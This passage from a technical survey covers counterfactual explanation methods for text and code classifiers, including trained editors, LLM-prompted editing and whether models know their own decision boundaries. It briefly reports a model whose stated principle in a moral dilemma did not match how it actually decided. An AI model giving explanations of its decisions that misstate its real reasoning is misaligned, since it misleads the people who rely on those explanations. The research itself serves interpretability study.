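RELITC changed 12.4% of the words in these reviews and MiCE 23.9%, although both hid about 17% of the tokens. This is probably because MiCE uses T5, which can fill a short gap with a long phrase, while RELITC uses BERT, which has to return one token for each one hidden. RELITC therefore can't turn "loved" into "didn't like" unless it also hides a neighbouring word. It flipped 94.3% of the reviews, compared with 99.9% for MiCE. On tweets labelled as sexist or not, its flip rate fell to 78.4%, against 98.3% for MiCE, and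 most of its failures were attempts to make a harmless tweet sexist. Only 15% of the training tweets were sexist, so the editor was trained on few examples of the text it had to produce in those cases.

CREST changes how the editor chooses the gaps. It trains a *rationaliser*, a pair of networks in which one selects some of the words and the other has to classify the text from those words alone. The user sets a budget $B$, and the selection can't exceed $\lceil Bn \rceil$ of the $n$ tokens. CREST hides the selected words and has T5 fill them for the target label, with no binary search. Treviso and colleagues compared it with MiCE on IMDB reviews:

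| Source of the edit | Has the intended label | Perplexity | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiCE, binary search | 72.1% | 76.7 | 0.20 |
| MiCE, 50% hidden | 83.2% | 89.9 | 0.65 |
| CREST, 30% hidden | 75.8% | 67.3 | 0.33 |
| CREST, 50% hidden | 93.2% | 50.7 | 0.66 |
| People | 93.4% | 72.9 | 0.14 |

Treviso and colleagues conclude that strict minimality makes counterfactuals less valid and less fluent. Raising CREST's budget from 30% to 50% improves both scores but doubles the edit distance. However, people matched CREST's best validity with about a fifth of the changes, so the trade-off comes largely from the editing models rather than the language. CREST's perplexity of 50.7 is well below the 66.5 of real reviews, which may mean that its text is blander rather than better. In a small study with two raters per dataset, the raters found human edits the most natural, followed by CREST's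 and then MiCE's.

The second column also needs careful interpretation because it comes from a separate classifier, not from the model that guided the edits. An edit that flips the explained model but not another classifier may have exposed a quirk of the explained model, which an explanation should do. CREST has the opposite problem because its gaps mark the words that matter to the rationaliser. If the rationaliser isn't the model being explained, the gaps may miss the words that matter to that model.

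### Plausibility from sentence pairs and from a discriminator

MiCE, RELITC and CREST learn what plausible text looks like by restoring real text from the task. For Polyjuice, Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) instead fine-tuned GPT-2 on several collections of sentence pairs, in which one sentence is an altered version of the other. This lets a user choose the type of change, such as a negation or an insertion, and where to make it.

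The explained model plays no part in writing the text. To get an explanation, a user generates many variants, runs the model on all of them and keeps those that change its output most. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) questions whether Polyjuice's output reflects the model at all, since the model only filters the variants. Bhan and colleagues add that Polyjuice needs example pairs for training, which many classification tasks don't have.

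Without guidance, most of Polyjuice's variants don't flip the label, and the problem is worse for long texts. Treviso and colleagues found that its versions of IMDB reviews averaged 95 tokens, compared with 184 for the originals, and that a separate classifier assigned the opposite label to 36.7% of them. Polyjuice is better suited to exploring how a model responds to many kinds of change than to explaining one decision.

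CounterfactualGAN, by Robeer and colleagues, makes plausibility a contest between two networks. BERT turns a text into embeddings, a *generator* alters them to suit a target label, and a decoder turns the result back into words. Meanwhile a *discriminator* learns to tell altered embeddings from those of real texts in the dataset. The generator trains on the sum

$$L_{\text{adv}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{tgt}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{rec}}.$$

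The first term is large when the discriminator classifies the text as fake, so it enforces plausibility. The second is large when the discriminator, which imitates the explained model, doesn't predict the target label for the text. The third penalises the generator if it can't reconstruct the original text from the altered one, which discourages needless changes. After training, the generator can produce a counterfactual for any input in one pass.

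Robeer and colleagues prefer a larger change in meaning, as long as the two texts remain related, because they argue that a reader has to notice what changed. They measure this change as the distance between the texts' embeddings. In their tests, 196 people compared CounterfactualGAN's texts with those of four methods that delete or replace words. The participants found CounterfactualGAN's text more natural in 51% to 84% of comparisons, depending on the dataset and the rival method.

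Later tests went much worse. Treviso and colleagues could not get the training to converge on IMDB, possibly because the reviews are long. In another study, CounterfactualGAN turned "This is one of Polanski's best films" into "this is one of shot kingdom intelligence' s all".

### One opaque model explaining another

The title of Delaunay, Galárraga and Largouët's *Does It Make Sense to Explain a Black Box With Another Black Box?* (2023) raises the main objection to trained editors. A neural network decides what to change and what to write instead, nobody can inspect its reasons, and its knowledge and biases end up in the explanation.

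The objection doesn't affect the truth of any single counterfactual. If the explained model labels the edited text negative, that is a fact about that model, wherever the text came from. But an editor, like a plausibility filter, can leave out some edits that would flip the label. MiCE could expose the reliance on scores because its editor, T5, had been trained on reviews that contained scores. An editor trained on reviews without scores might have changed only adjectives.

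The labels used to train the editor can also bias it. An editor trained on correct labels learns which words people consider negative, while one trained on the explained model's predictions learns which words that model treats as negative. Ross and colleagues tried both on IMDB and found little difference (18.5% of words changed against 17.3%), but their classifier was 95.9% accurate, so the two sets of labels were nearly identical. For a less accurate model, the predictions seem the better choice.

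Delaunay and colleagues tested whether opaque editors at least produce better counterfactuals. They compared six methods on fake headlines, spam messages and sentences from film reviews, with 100 texts for each method and classifier. SEDC masks words. Growing Net, their own method, swaps words for synonyms, antonyms and other close relatives in WordNet, a hand-made dictionary of word relations. It tries 2,000 random versions with one word changed, then 2,000 with two, and so on until one flips the classifier's label. Growing Language does the same with words that have similar embeddings. The other three are Polyjuice, CounterfactualGAN and xSPELLS. xSPELLS adds random noise to a compressed representation of the text and decodes the result. The table gives the flip rates for a BERT-like classifier.

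| Method | Headlines | Spam | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEDC | 100% | 56% | 98% |
| Growing Net | 88% | 84% | 90% |
| Growing Language | 77% | 17% | 92% |
| Polyjuice | 21% | 16% | 29% |
| xSPELLS | 77% | 91% | 91% |
| CounterfactualGAN | 9% | 3% | 48% |

Of the opaque methods, only xSPELLS performed about as well as the transparent ones, and it changed the texts more than any other method did. A small change in a text's compressed representation can change its wording a lot. Growing Net stayed closer to the original texts than the opaque methods did and took 1 to 11 seconds per text. In the Polanski sentence, Growing Language only changed "best" to "worst".

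CounterfactualGAN scored highest on plausibility, as measured by a GPT model, even though it produced outputs like "shot kingdom intelligence". Its rank is therefore better evidence that language-model scoring is unreliable than that the editor writes plausible text. SEDC and Polyjuice scored lowest, and the two word-swapping methods scored about as well as xSPELLS.

The results are a good reason to try a dictionary before a neural editor on short texts. They don't show how a dictionary compares with MiCE, which Delaunay and colleagues left out because it takes so much computation. They class MiCE as partially transparent because its search takes place among words. Their texts averaged 12 to 21 words, and texts that short seldom need coordinated changes. A dictionary also has biases. For example, WordNet would never replace 7/10 with 4/10. But anyone can read a dictionary's list of permitted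 swaps and see what is missing.

### When no plausible text exists

Sometimes the change of interest can't be expressed naturally in text. Suppose a classifier guesses people's occupations from short biographies, and someone wants to know whether it relies on gender. Replacing "she" with "he" leaves every other detail associated with gender unchanged, such as a degree from a women's college, so the result may describe a person who couldn't exist.

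Lemberger and Saillenfest (2024), in *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations*, change the text's embedding instead of its words. Let $x$ be the embedding and $Z$ the attribute, here gender. They first remove the directions in which embeddings vary together with $Z$, and then put back what one would expect for the new value $z$:

$$x^{\perp} = Px, \qquad x_{Z \leftarrow z} = x^{\perp} + W(z)\,x^{\perp} + b(z).$$

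The matrix $P$ removes information about gender, so that no linear classifier can predict gender from $x^{\perp}$ better than it could by always giving the same answer. For an attribute with two values, $P$ removes only one of BERT's 768 dimensions, so the embedding keeps nearly all the other information about the text. $W(z)$ and $b(z)$ come from a linear regression on real texts with the value $z$, which keeps the new embedding close to the embeddings of those texts. The method thus has its own versions of closeness and plausibility, but it fixes the change in advance and observes the effect, whereas an editor searches for a change that flips the label.

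To check the method, Lemberger and Saillenfest built sentences about people's moods that they could also edit directly to change gender or race. A classifier gave the altered embedding and the altered text the same label about 83% of the time when the attribute had no connection with mood in the training data. When they built in a strong connection, agreement fell to between 72% and 74%. Altering the embedding is therefore a less reliable substitute for editing the text when the classifier is biased, and biased classifiers are the ones people most want to examine.

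On restaurant reviews, altering the embeddings produced roughly the right average effects. When people rewrote reviews so that bad food became good, the predicted rating rose by 1.83 stars, compared with 2.15 stars when the embeddings were altered. For service, the increases were 1.36 and 2.02 stars.

In a test on biographies, the classifier correctly labelled some men as interior designers after the change of gender. It had labelled 38% of these men as architects before the change. However, readers cannot tell whether an altered embedding makes sense by looking at it. The method also assumes that the embedding stores gender linearly, and it tests only the classifier that reads the embedding, not the network that produced it.

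### Other languages and specialised text

Ross and colleagues tested MiCE only on English and built it on a software library that has since fallen out of use. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Domain Specific NLP Systems*, Benoit Cea (2026) rebuilt MiCE with a small multilingual version of T5 and applied it to Chilean tweets, some of them hate speech, and to Spanish radiology reports.

A radiology report can mention nodules, a cyst, both or neither, so it has no single opposite label. Benoit Cea therefore picks one finding and tries to reverse it. MiCE's usual scores measure only the size of a gradient, so a word that is evidence for nodules and one that is evidence against them can rank equally. Benoit Cea's version also uses the sign, which raised the average flip rate on these reports from about 95% to about 99%. On the tweets, the flip rate was above 99% in every setting.

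The edits did much worse on naturalness than on validity. The radiology reports had an average perplexity of 166 before editing and between 310 and 364 after it, as measured with a multilingual language model. One edit replaced "coronarios" (coronary) with "costarios", which is not a Spanish word, and a doctor would certainly notice it. A few extreme texts can strongly affect averages like these, so small differences between settings mean little. For the edited IMDB reviews, average perplexity was 71 on a sample of 100 and 319 on a sample of 1,000.

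Benoit Cea hoped to improve fluency by choosing the edits whose text best matched the domain's statistics. On the tweets, this method gave the most fluent edits when the label in front of the text was in Spanish and the least fluent when it was in English. On the radiology reports, it did worse on average than counting edits.

In *Macro* (2026), a language model writes counterfactuals to its own predictions, without a separate gap-filling editor. It writes several for each input, in several languages. The method ranks them by validity (whether they reach the target label) and sparsity (how little of the input they change), then forms pairs of a better and a worse one. Further training makes the model more likely to write the better text of each pair. This trains the model directly on writing counterfactuals, whereas MiCE trains its editor only to restore the original words. But the training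 also changes the model that the counterfactuals are supposed to explain, so anyone who wants to explain the original model has to keep a copy and check every flip on it.

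## Prompting large language models for counterfactuals

MiCE and similar editors need new training for each task. A large language model can rewrite a review or a news article on request, and its text is usually fluent, so plausible edits are far easier to produce than with a search that swaps one word at a time. Flipping the label with a small edit is harder, because the language model has no information about how the classifier assigns labels.

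Users can also ask a language model to explain one of its own decisions with a counterfactual. The model then has to predict its own answer to an input it has not yet received, rather than guess how another model works.

### Prompts that ask for an edit

*Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (Bhattacharjee, Moraffah and colleagues, 2024) proposes FIZLE, a method that needs no training data and no examples in the prompt. It can use either of two prompts. The direct prompt names the task, gives the text and the classifier's label, and instructs the language model to make minimal changes that would turn this label into a specified different one. The two-step prompt instructs the model to list the words that caused the label, and then to change as few of those words as possible.

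In both versions, the classifier only supplies the original label. The list of words in the two-step version is the language model's guess about which words led the classifier to that label.

The results for FIZLE, which McAleese and Keane later compared with older methods, clearly show a trade-off between flipping a classifier's prediction and keeping the edits small. The table gives some of Bhattacharjee and colleagues' results for classifiers based on a compressed version of BERT. Edit distance is the number of changed characters divided by the length of the longer text.

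| Editor and prompt | Film reviews: flip rate | Film reviews: edit distance | News topics: flip rate | News topics: edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, direct | 99.6% | 0.23 | 84.4% | 0.28 |
| GPT-4, two-step | 97.2% | 0.14 | 82.4% | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o, direct | 99.6% | 0.56 | 90.1% | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o, two-step | 93.6% | 0.39 | 62.5% | 0.19 |
| Llama 3 8B, direct | 97.3% | 0.52 | 75.4% | 0.51 |
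| Llama 3 8B, two-step | 91.0% | 0.45 | 47.5% | 0.20 |

Across seven language models and three datasets, the two-step prompt gave smaller edits in 20 of the 21 comparisons, and the other was nearly a tie. It also usually flipped fewer labels, at least with the stronger models. For GPT-4o on news articles, the flip rate fell from 90.1% to 62.5%, while similarity to the original rose from 0.41 to 0.74.

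Asking for minimal changes does not guarantee them, even from a newer model. With the direct prompt, GPT-4o rewrote more than half of each news article on average, about twice as much as GPT-4, but its flip rate was only six percentage points higher.

These tests cover only texts that the classifier labelled correctly, and both prompts tell the language model that the label is correct. This makes the task easier, because when the classifier is right about a review, general knowledge of how people praise and criticise films is a good guide to what would change its label. That knowledge may not be a good guide for a developer who wants to know why the classifier got a review wrong.

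### Giving the editor information about the classifier

*Guiding LLMs to Generate High-Fidelity and High-Quality Counterfactual Explanations for Text Classification* (Nguyen, Seifert and Schlötterer, 2025) tests two ways to use the classifier when generating counterfactuals with an LLM. The first, classifier-guided generation (CGG), uses it before the edit. A gradient attribution method scores the words, and the prompt lists the top 25% along with the text. The prompt also contains one example of a text and its counterfactual, labelled by the classifier.

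The other method, classifier-guided validation (CGV), uses the classifier after the edit. The language model writes several candidates, the classifier labels them all, and the program keeps the one closest to the original text among those that get the target label.

Nguyen and colleagues used five candidates for each film review and ten for each sentence pair in the SNLI dataset. For each pair, the classifier decides whether the second sentence, the hypothesis, follows from the first, the premise, contradicts it, or does neither. The results below are for Llama 3.1 8B as the editor and BERT models as the classifiers. "Edits" is the average Levenshtein distance in tokens.

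| Prompt | Film reviews: flip rate | Film reviews: edits | Sentence pairs: flip rate | Sentence pairs: edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One example only | 93% | 46.2 | 45% | 5.3 |
| CGG (list important words) | 94% | 45.4 | 40% | 4.4 |
| CGV (test candidates) | 99% | 34.6 | 84% | 3.7 |
| Both | 100% | 32.7 | 73% | 3.3 |

Testing candidates raised the flip rate much more than listing words did, and it also made the edits smaller. On sentence pairs, the word list lowered the flip rate, even though it led the language models to change 70–75% of the listed words, compared with at most 40% without the list. The list doesn't show what to write in place of those words.

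In one pair, the premise describes a young man standing outside a laundromat and the hypothesis is that a man is standing. Llama 2 had to edit the premise so that the hypothesis no longer followed from it. It changed the important word "standing" to "stands", which didn't change the meaning. Nguyen and colleagues also suggest that the words that matter for the current label may not be the ones that matter for reaching a different label.

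The list also makes the text slightly less natural, probably because it forces changes in places the editor would have left unchanged. On film reviews, average perplexity rose from 46 to 56 with CGG, but only to 48 with CGV.

Sampling more candidates won't fix every failure. If each candidate for a sentence pair had an independent 45% chance of flipping the label, at least one of ten would succeed more than 99% of the time. The actual rate was 84%, so the editor seems to fail repeatedly in the same way on some pairs.

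Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether the language models follow the classifier or their own knowledge of the task. They trained a simple classifier on film reviews with the labels swapped, so it classified only 17% of ordinary reviews correctly. If this classifier labels a harsh review positive, the review has to be made kinder to change the label to "negative", but a language model that follows the usual meaning of the word will make it harsher.

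Although the prompts described the label swap, the flip rate of CGG fell from 94% to 28% with Llama 3.1 and from 97% to 38% with GPT-4o-mini. The flip rate of CGV fell from 99% to 76% with Llama 3.1 and to 79% with GPT-4o-mini. The classifier with swapped labels also used logistic regression, while the ordinary one used BERT, but this difference seems unlikely to cause such a large drop.

An unguided language model therefore works best on classifiers that behave as people would expect. If a classifier has learned something strange, the language model's edits mostly reflect its own understanding of the task, and the few that flip the classifier's label may do so by accident. Running the classifier on each candidate at least removes the edits that don't flip the label.

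### Trying again after a failure

CGV discards a failed candidate without learning anything from it. iFlip, the method that Wang and colleagues published in January 2026, instead returns the failed text to the editor and asks for a better one:

1. *Generate.* The editor $G$ receives the original text $x$, its label $y$ and the target label $y'$, and writes a first candidate $x'_0$.
2. *Test.* The explained model labels the candidate. If the label is $y'$, the program returns the candidate and stops.
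3. *Return feedback.* If the test fails, the editor receives the original, the failed candidate and some feedback $f_k$, and writes a new candidate:

$$x'_k = G(x,\, x'_{k-1},\, y,\, y',\, f_k).$$

The program then goes back to the test, and gives up after a fixed number of rounds.

Wang and colleagues tried three kinds of feedback. The first is the probability that the explained model gives to its current label, which shows the editor how far the last attempt was from success. The second is a list of the most important words according to an attribution method. The third is the language model's own critique of its failed edit. They also combined all three.

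Averaged over datasets and editors, iFlip's flip rate was 78.8% higher than that of three other prompting methods, including FIZLE and CGG, and its counterfactuals were 4.95% less similar to the originals. Both figures are relative, so a 78.8% increase would raise a flip rate of 40% to about 72%.

The averages hide large differences between tasks. On film reviews, with Llama 3.3 70B as editor and the written critique as feedback, iFlip did better than FIZLE on both counts: the flip rate rose from 0.924 to 0.996, and similarity from 0.868 to 0.895. On news articles, the same editor paid a clear price for its flips:

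| Method | Flip rate | Similarity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIZLE, direct prompt | 0.416 | 0.707 | 57 |
| CGG | 0.526 | 0.694 | 122 |
| iFlip, written critique | 0.900 | 0.527 | 64 |
| iFlip, combined feedback | 0.975 | 0.460 | 66 |

Some loss of similarity is unavoidable here because the labels are topics. FIZLE's failures probably also inflate its average similarity, since an edit too small to flip the label stays close to the original. With Qwen3-32B as editor, FIZLE had a similarity of 0.864 on these articles but flipped only 16% of them. Comparing only the articles that both methods flipped would show how much of the similarity gap is real.

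The repeated attempts seem to matter more than the feedback. With the small model OLMo 2 7B as editor, FIZLE flipped 31% of the news articles. A version of iFlip that asked for revisions without any feedback flipped 74%. The best single kind of feedback, a word list from the attribution method SHAP, raised this to 80%, but a list of random words raised it to 79%. Listing the words that SHAP and the other attribution methods ranked most important, rather than least important, raised the flip rate by only about 1%, although it made the edits about 11% smaller. Wang and colleagues observe that language models often rephrase whole sentences instead of changing only the listed words.

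The written critique gave the most consistent gains of any single signal, but it takes much longer because the language model has to write more text. Someone producing many counterfactuals could reasonably start with the loop alone, or with the explained model's probability, which adds almost no time.

Stopping at the first flip gives iFlip a higher flip rate. When Wang and colleagues let the loop continue, later revisions sometimes undid a valid counterfactual. The extra rounds made the text more fluent but usually changed more of it. A program could avoid the lost flips by saving every valid candidate, as Gilo and Markovitch's search does. Like other programs that stop at the first success, iFlip may still return a larger edit than necessary.

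In a small user study, three people rated counterfactuals for ten news articles on a six-point scale. Overall satisfaction averaged 5.1 for iFlip, 2.9 for FIZLE and 2.7 for CGG. FIZLE and CGG often changed only some mentions of a person or organisation, which left the article inconsistent and its label unchanged.

### How to measure whether a model knows its own boundary

A language model can explain its own answers through a similar procedure. The model first answers a question, then writes a changed input intended to change its answer. Researchers test this self-generated counterfactual by giving the changed input to the same model in a new conversation, because an earlier answer in the context could influence the next one.

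This test establishes validity but not minimality, since nobody knows the closest counterfactual in ordinary text. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) solved this problem by using very small input spaces. In the income task, the model decides whether a person earns more than $50,000, given their age (80 values) and education (24 levels), which allows 1,920 possible people. In the second task, it decides whether a house costs more than $1.5 million, given its area and numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors (1,600 houses). In the third, it decides whether a patient has heart disease, given age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol (1,936 patients).

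The researchers used a template to turn each case in a table into a few sentences for the language model, and they collected its answer to every case. They could then look up whether any proposed counterfactual flipped the answer, and find the nearest one that did.

They measure distance by dividing the change in each of the $p$ features by that feature's range and taking the average:

$$d(z, z') = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{k=1}^{p} \frac{|z_k - z'_k|}{\max(z_k) - \min(z_k)}.$$

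A distance of 0 means that the cases are identical, and 1 that they lie at opposite ends of every feature. If $z_M$ is the nearest case with the other answer, the *excess distance* of a valid counterfactual $z'$ is

$$\text{ED} = d(z, z') - d(z, z_M).$$

For example, suppose a model predicts a price below $1.5 million for a house with 5,000 square feet, three bedrooms, two bathrooms and two floors, and the nearest house it predicts above that price differs only in having 6,000 square feet. Areas run from 500 to 10,000, so the distance between the two houses is $(1{,}000/9{,}500)/4 \approx 0.03$. If the model instead gives the largest house in the table as its counterfactual, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors, the distance is about 0.59 and the excess about 0.56. This counterfactual is valid, but it shows a reader only that the model predicts a high price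 for a very large house.

### Valid or small, but rarely both

Mayne and colleagues tested seven models: Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, two versions of DeepSeek-R1, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3. They first asked for a counterfactual without mentioning its size. In separate conversations, they asked for the smallest change that would flip the answer and explained how to calculate the distance. The table gives averages over the seven models.

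| Task | Valid, any size | Excess distance | Valid, minimal requested | Excess distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 97.1% | 0.13 | 36.3% | 0.02 |
| House prices | 95.6% | 0.36 | 19.6% | 0.03 |
| Heart disease | 97.9% | 0.36 | 27.1% | 0.02 |

When the prompt set no limit on the size of edits, the models nearly always flipped their answers, but with edits far larger than necessary. When o3 had to make a house cost more than $1.5 million, it chose the largest house in the table 46% of the time. When the prompt asked for minimal edits, most of the edits were too small to change the answer. Across all models and tasks, the share of edits that were exactly minimal rose from 2.9% to 14.9%, and no model exceeded 32% on any task.

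The small excess distances in the last column are less impressive than they look, because they are averaged only over valid counterfactuals and leave out the failures. A model that always makes a tiny edit succeeds when the original case is already close to the boundary, and in those cases a tiny edit is nearly minimal.

Mayne and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between validity and minimality. The models face it only because they don't know where their answers change. In these tables, any case whose answer can be flipped has a valid minimal counterfactual by definition, and a program that has all the answers finds it immediately. In ordinary text, by contrast, a small edit that is both valid and natural may not exist.

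The tables also leave plausibility aside, since they contain every combination of values, including a 17-year-old with a doctorate.

### The causes they tested

The task would be unfair if a model's answers varied from one run to the next, because no fixed nearest counterfactual would exist. To check for this, Mayne and colleagues wrote 50 versions of the income question with o3's help and gave them to Llama 3.3 70B, using settings that make its answers more random. The answers varied only in a narrow band around the decision boundary, and 91.4% of the counterfactuals that originally failed also failed under all 50 versions.

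Errors in calculating distances may also explain some of the failures of Gemma, Llama, Claude and GPT-4.1. In a separate test, the models had to pick the nearest of four houses, where guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Gemma, Llama, Claude and GPT-4.1 were right in 58–72% of trials, while o3 was right every time and the two DeepSeek models in at least 98% of trials. o3 and the DeepSeek models are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, but they were no better at finding counterfactuals overall. Even o3's minimal edits were valid only 50%, 40% and 32% of the time on the three tasks.

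That leaves self-prediction. A model has to know how it would answer cases near the original to find a minimal counterfactual. Mayne and colleagues read 30 of the reasoning texts that the larger DeepSeek model wrote for house prices. The model compared the distances of several candidates correctly, but never checked whether a candidate would change its own answer. Instead it reasoned about what makes houses expensive in general, or about the decision boundary of some other model that it could not examine.

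The researchers then prompted the model to follow a six-step procedure. It had to propose a candidate, imagine receiving it in a new conversation, predict its own answer, and move the candidate closer to the original or further away depending on the prediction. It had to try at least five candidates before choosing one. The model followed the steps, but its predictions of its own answers were often wrong. Validity rose only from 21.4% to 23.3%, and excess distance rose from 0.025 to 0.033.

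Mayne and colleagues point out that ordinary training gives a model no incentive to learn this skill, because it doesn't reward the model for predicting what it would do in a separate conversation. Pretraining rewards predicting text about the world, and later training rewards correct or helpful answers.

The results also held for 20 other wordings of the request and three other distance measures, so better phrasing is unlikely to help much. A simpler remedy is to replace the imagined prediction in the six-step procedure with a real one. A program can run each candidate in a new conversation and return the result. This is the iFlip loop, with the same model serving as both the editor and the model being explained. For a single numerical feature, the program can also repeatedly halve the interval between a value that keeps the answer and one that flips it. Finding the flip among 20 areas this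 way takes about five runs if the answer changes only once across them.

### Larger models flip their own labels more often

In September 2026, Kalyvas and colleagues reported more encouraging results on real text. They tested ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each model labelled film reviews and examples from a two-label version of SNLI, then wrote counterfactuals to its own labels.

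Flip rates rose steeply with model size. Llama's flip rate on film reviews, averaged over three kinds of prompt, rose from 4% for the smallest model to 89% for the largest, and Qwen's rose from 12% to 87%. In a regression that also accounts for dataset, model family and prompt, each doubling in size adds about 12 percentage points to the flip rate.

This slope is an average, and it must flatten as flip rates approach 100%. Most of the gain came from the small models. With the plain prompt on film reviews, Llama's flip rates were 3% at 1 billion parameters, 44% at 3 billion, 80% at 8 billion and 82% at 70 billion. The regression would predict a gain of 37 points from 8 billion to 70 billion, which is about three doublings, but the actual gain was two points.

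The larger models also more often edited words that human annotators had marked as evidence. Model size had much less effect on how close the edited text stayed to the original.

Kalyvas and colleagues also compared prompts. The plain prompt gives the model its earlier label in a fresh conversation. The second keeps the original conversation open while the model writes the edit, and it had the highest flip rate in 12 of the 20 combinations of model and task. The third, the rationale-guided prompt, follows FIZLE in having the model first list the words behind its label and then edit only those. It produced the closest edits in 15 combinations and the best agreement with human annotators, also in 15.

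They conclude that the rationale-guided prompt makes explanations look better but less faithful, by which they mean that fewer edits flip the label. Their figures only partly support this. Averaged over all 20 combinations, the flip rate was 63% with the rationale-guided prompt, 62% with the plain one and 65% with the open conversation. The drop in flip rate is clearest for the larger Qwen models. For Qwen 32B on film reviews, the rationale-guided prompt reduced the share of text changed from about 26% to about 10%, but the flip rate fell from 92% to 82%.

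FIZLE's two-step prompt involves the same trade-off when it is used to edit text for another model. The listed words may be the ones a person would pick, but that model's label may also depend on other words.

### Why the two studies disagree about capability

Mayne and colleagues found no clear relation between a model's general ability and its counterfactuals, while Kalyvas and colleagues call model size the strongest determinant of quality. These findings are compatible because the studies used different measures, tasks and models.

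Kalyvas and colleagues count how often the label flips, and their closeness score measures how much of the original text survives. Neither score measures whether an edit was larger than necessary. In the example from their prompts, the review "The movie was dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" becomes "The movie was engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising." The label flips, but perhaps two of the three changes would have been enough. In a table of cases, the extra change would count as excess distance. By flip rate alone, the models in Mayne and colleagues' first test also did extremely well, averaging above 95% on every task.

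The tasks also require different knowledge. Any competent model can reverse a film review because it knows enough English to replace "dull" with its opposite, and its own judgement of the edited review will very probably change to match. A model also knows that larger houses cost more, but it can't work out from general knowledge whether its own answer changes at 6,000 square feet or at 7,500. It needs that figure to make a minimal edit on house prices. Film reviews require less precision because an edit can go well past the point where the model's answer changes.

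The range of model sizes explains much of the remaining difference between the studies. The smallest model in Mayne and colleagues' study has 27 billion parameters, whereas seven of Kalyvas and colleagues' ten have 14 billion or fewer. Kalyvas and colleagues' three larger models had flip rates between 82% and 96% across all tasks and prompts, with no consistent order among them. Very small models probably fail because they can't classify or edit text reliably. Once a model can do both, making it larger can raise its flip rate only slightly, and size does not seem to provide the self-knowledge that a minimal edit requires.

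### Evidence from newer models

No published study seems to have tested self-generated counterfactuals on the strongest models of late 2026. The newest models that Mayne, Kearns and colleagues tested date from early 2025, and those in Kalyvas and colleagues' study are older, so current models may do considerably better. Experiments on related tasks give some indication of how current models would do.

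Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on explanations in ordinary prose. Each model answered a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained its answer. A second model then predicted how the first would answer a similar case from the same dataset, once with the explanation and once without. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

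$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}.$$

If predictions are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 85% with it, the score is 25%. The models scored between 11% and 37%. Their own explanations helped more than those written by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that language models have some knowledge of their own decisions that an outsider lacks.

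Scores rose steadily with size among the weaker Qwen 3 models but showed no clear trend among the commercial ones. Mayne, Kang and colleagues suggest that size stops predicting scores past a modest level of capability, which fits Kalyvas and colleagues' flip rates.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led every predicting model to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Someone who read only the explanation would have thought the model applied this principle consistently, but changing one input showed that it did not.

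*Did the Model Use That?* (October 2026) evaluates twelve more recent models, including GPT-6.1-sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on 1,708 questions that involve a suggestion from the user, and requires each model to name what it relied on. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored lowest, with a balanced accuracy of 0.50, no better than chance. Nearly every response had the correct format, so formatting errors don't explain the low scores. Naming an influence is easier than finding the smallest change that would remove it.

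Training may give models an ability that prompting does not. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trains language models, including Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, to predict whether a given change to a conversation would alter their behaviour. The correct answers come from real experiments on the same model. This method supplies the kind of reward that Mayne, Kearns and colleagues found missing from ordinary training. However, the prediction is unnecessary for checking a single counterfactual because, as the paper points out, one could simply run the changed input.

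## Keeping counterfactual code small, valid and natural

Code is harder to edit than ordinary text because one wrong token can stop a program from running, while a sentence with one wrong word usually still makes sense. This strictness also makes code easier to check, since a compiler can test every candidate edit automatically and English has no comparable tool.

### Four levels of plausibility

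An edited program can be implausible in four ways. It may not parse, meaning that its brackets and keywords don't fit together. It may parse but not compile, for example because it uses a variable that doesn't exist. It may compile but use its names inconsistently. Finally, it may pass all these tests and still be code that no programmer would write. The C function below adds up the numbers in an array:

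```c
int add_up(int *a, int n) {
    int total = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)
        total += a[i];
    return total;
}
```

| Edit | Problem |
|---|---|
| `a[i]` becomes `a[i` | Doesn't parse, because a bracket is missing |
| `a[i]` becomes `a[k]` | Doesn't compile, because there is no `k` |
| `total += a[i]` becomes `n += a[i]` | Compiles, but changes only one of the three uses of `total` |
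| Every `total` becomes `qzxvw` | Consistent, but hardly anyone would choose this name |
| Every `total` becomes `result` | None |

Parsers and compilers either accept a program or reject it. Checking that names are used consistently requires a tool that tracks which occurrences of a name refer to the same variable. Naturalness is a matter of degree, so a language model or a person has to judge it. Compiling catches fewer errors in Python than in some other languages, because a misspelt variable in Python causes an error only when the line runs.

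*Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models* (2026) explains that arbitrary token changes easily cause syntax errors, so attacks on code models typically rename only identifiers that the programmer chose, and do so at every occurrence. The program still compiles, but renaming a local variable doesn't change what it does, so if the model's label flips, the result is an adversarial example. To change the correct answer, an editor has to alter the program's behaviour, and the edited code may no longer compile.

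### Replacing tokens with a masked language model

Before designing their method, Cito and colleagues showed three Facebook engineers about ten predictions each, along with possible counterfactuals. The engineers did not find edits useful if they changed one occurrence of an identifier and left the others. They also found explanations confusing when the edits were far apart. Cito and colleagues considered editing only the lines a developer had added, since those are easiest to act on, but decided against it because the models also use the deleted and surrounding lines.

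The resulting search has the same order as SEDC's, but it replaces tokens instead of deleting them:

1. Hide one token of the code change, have a masked language model suggest replacements, and run the explained model on each result. Any replacement that changes the prediction is an explanation.
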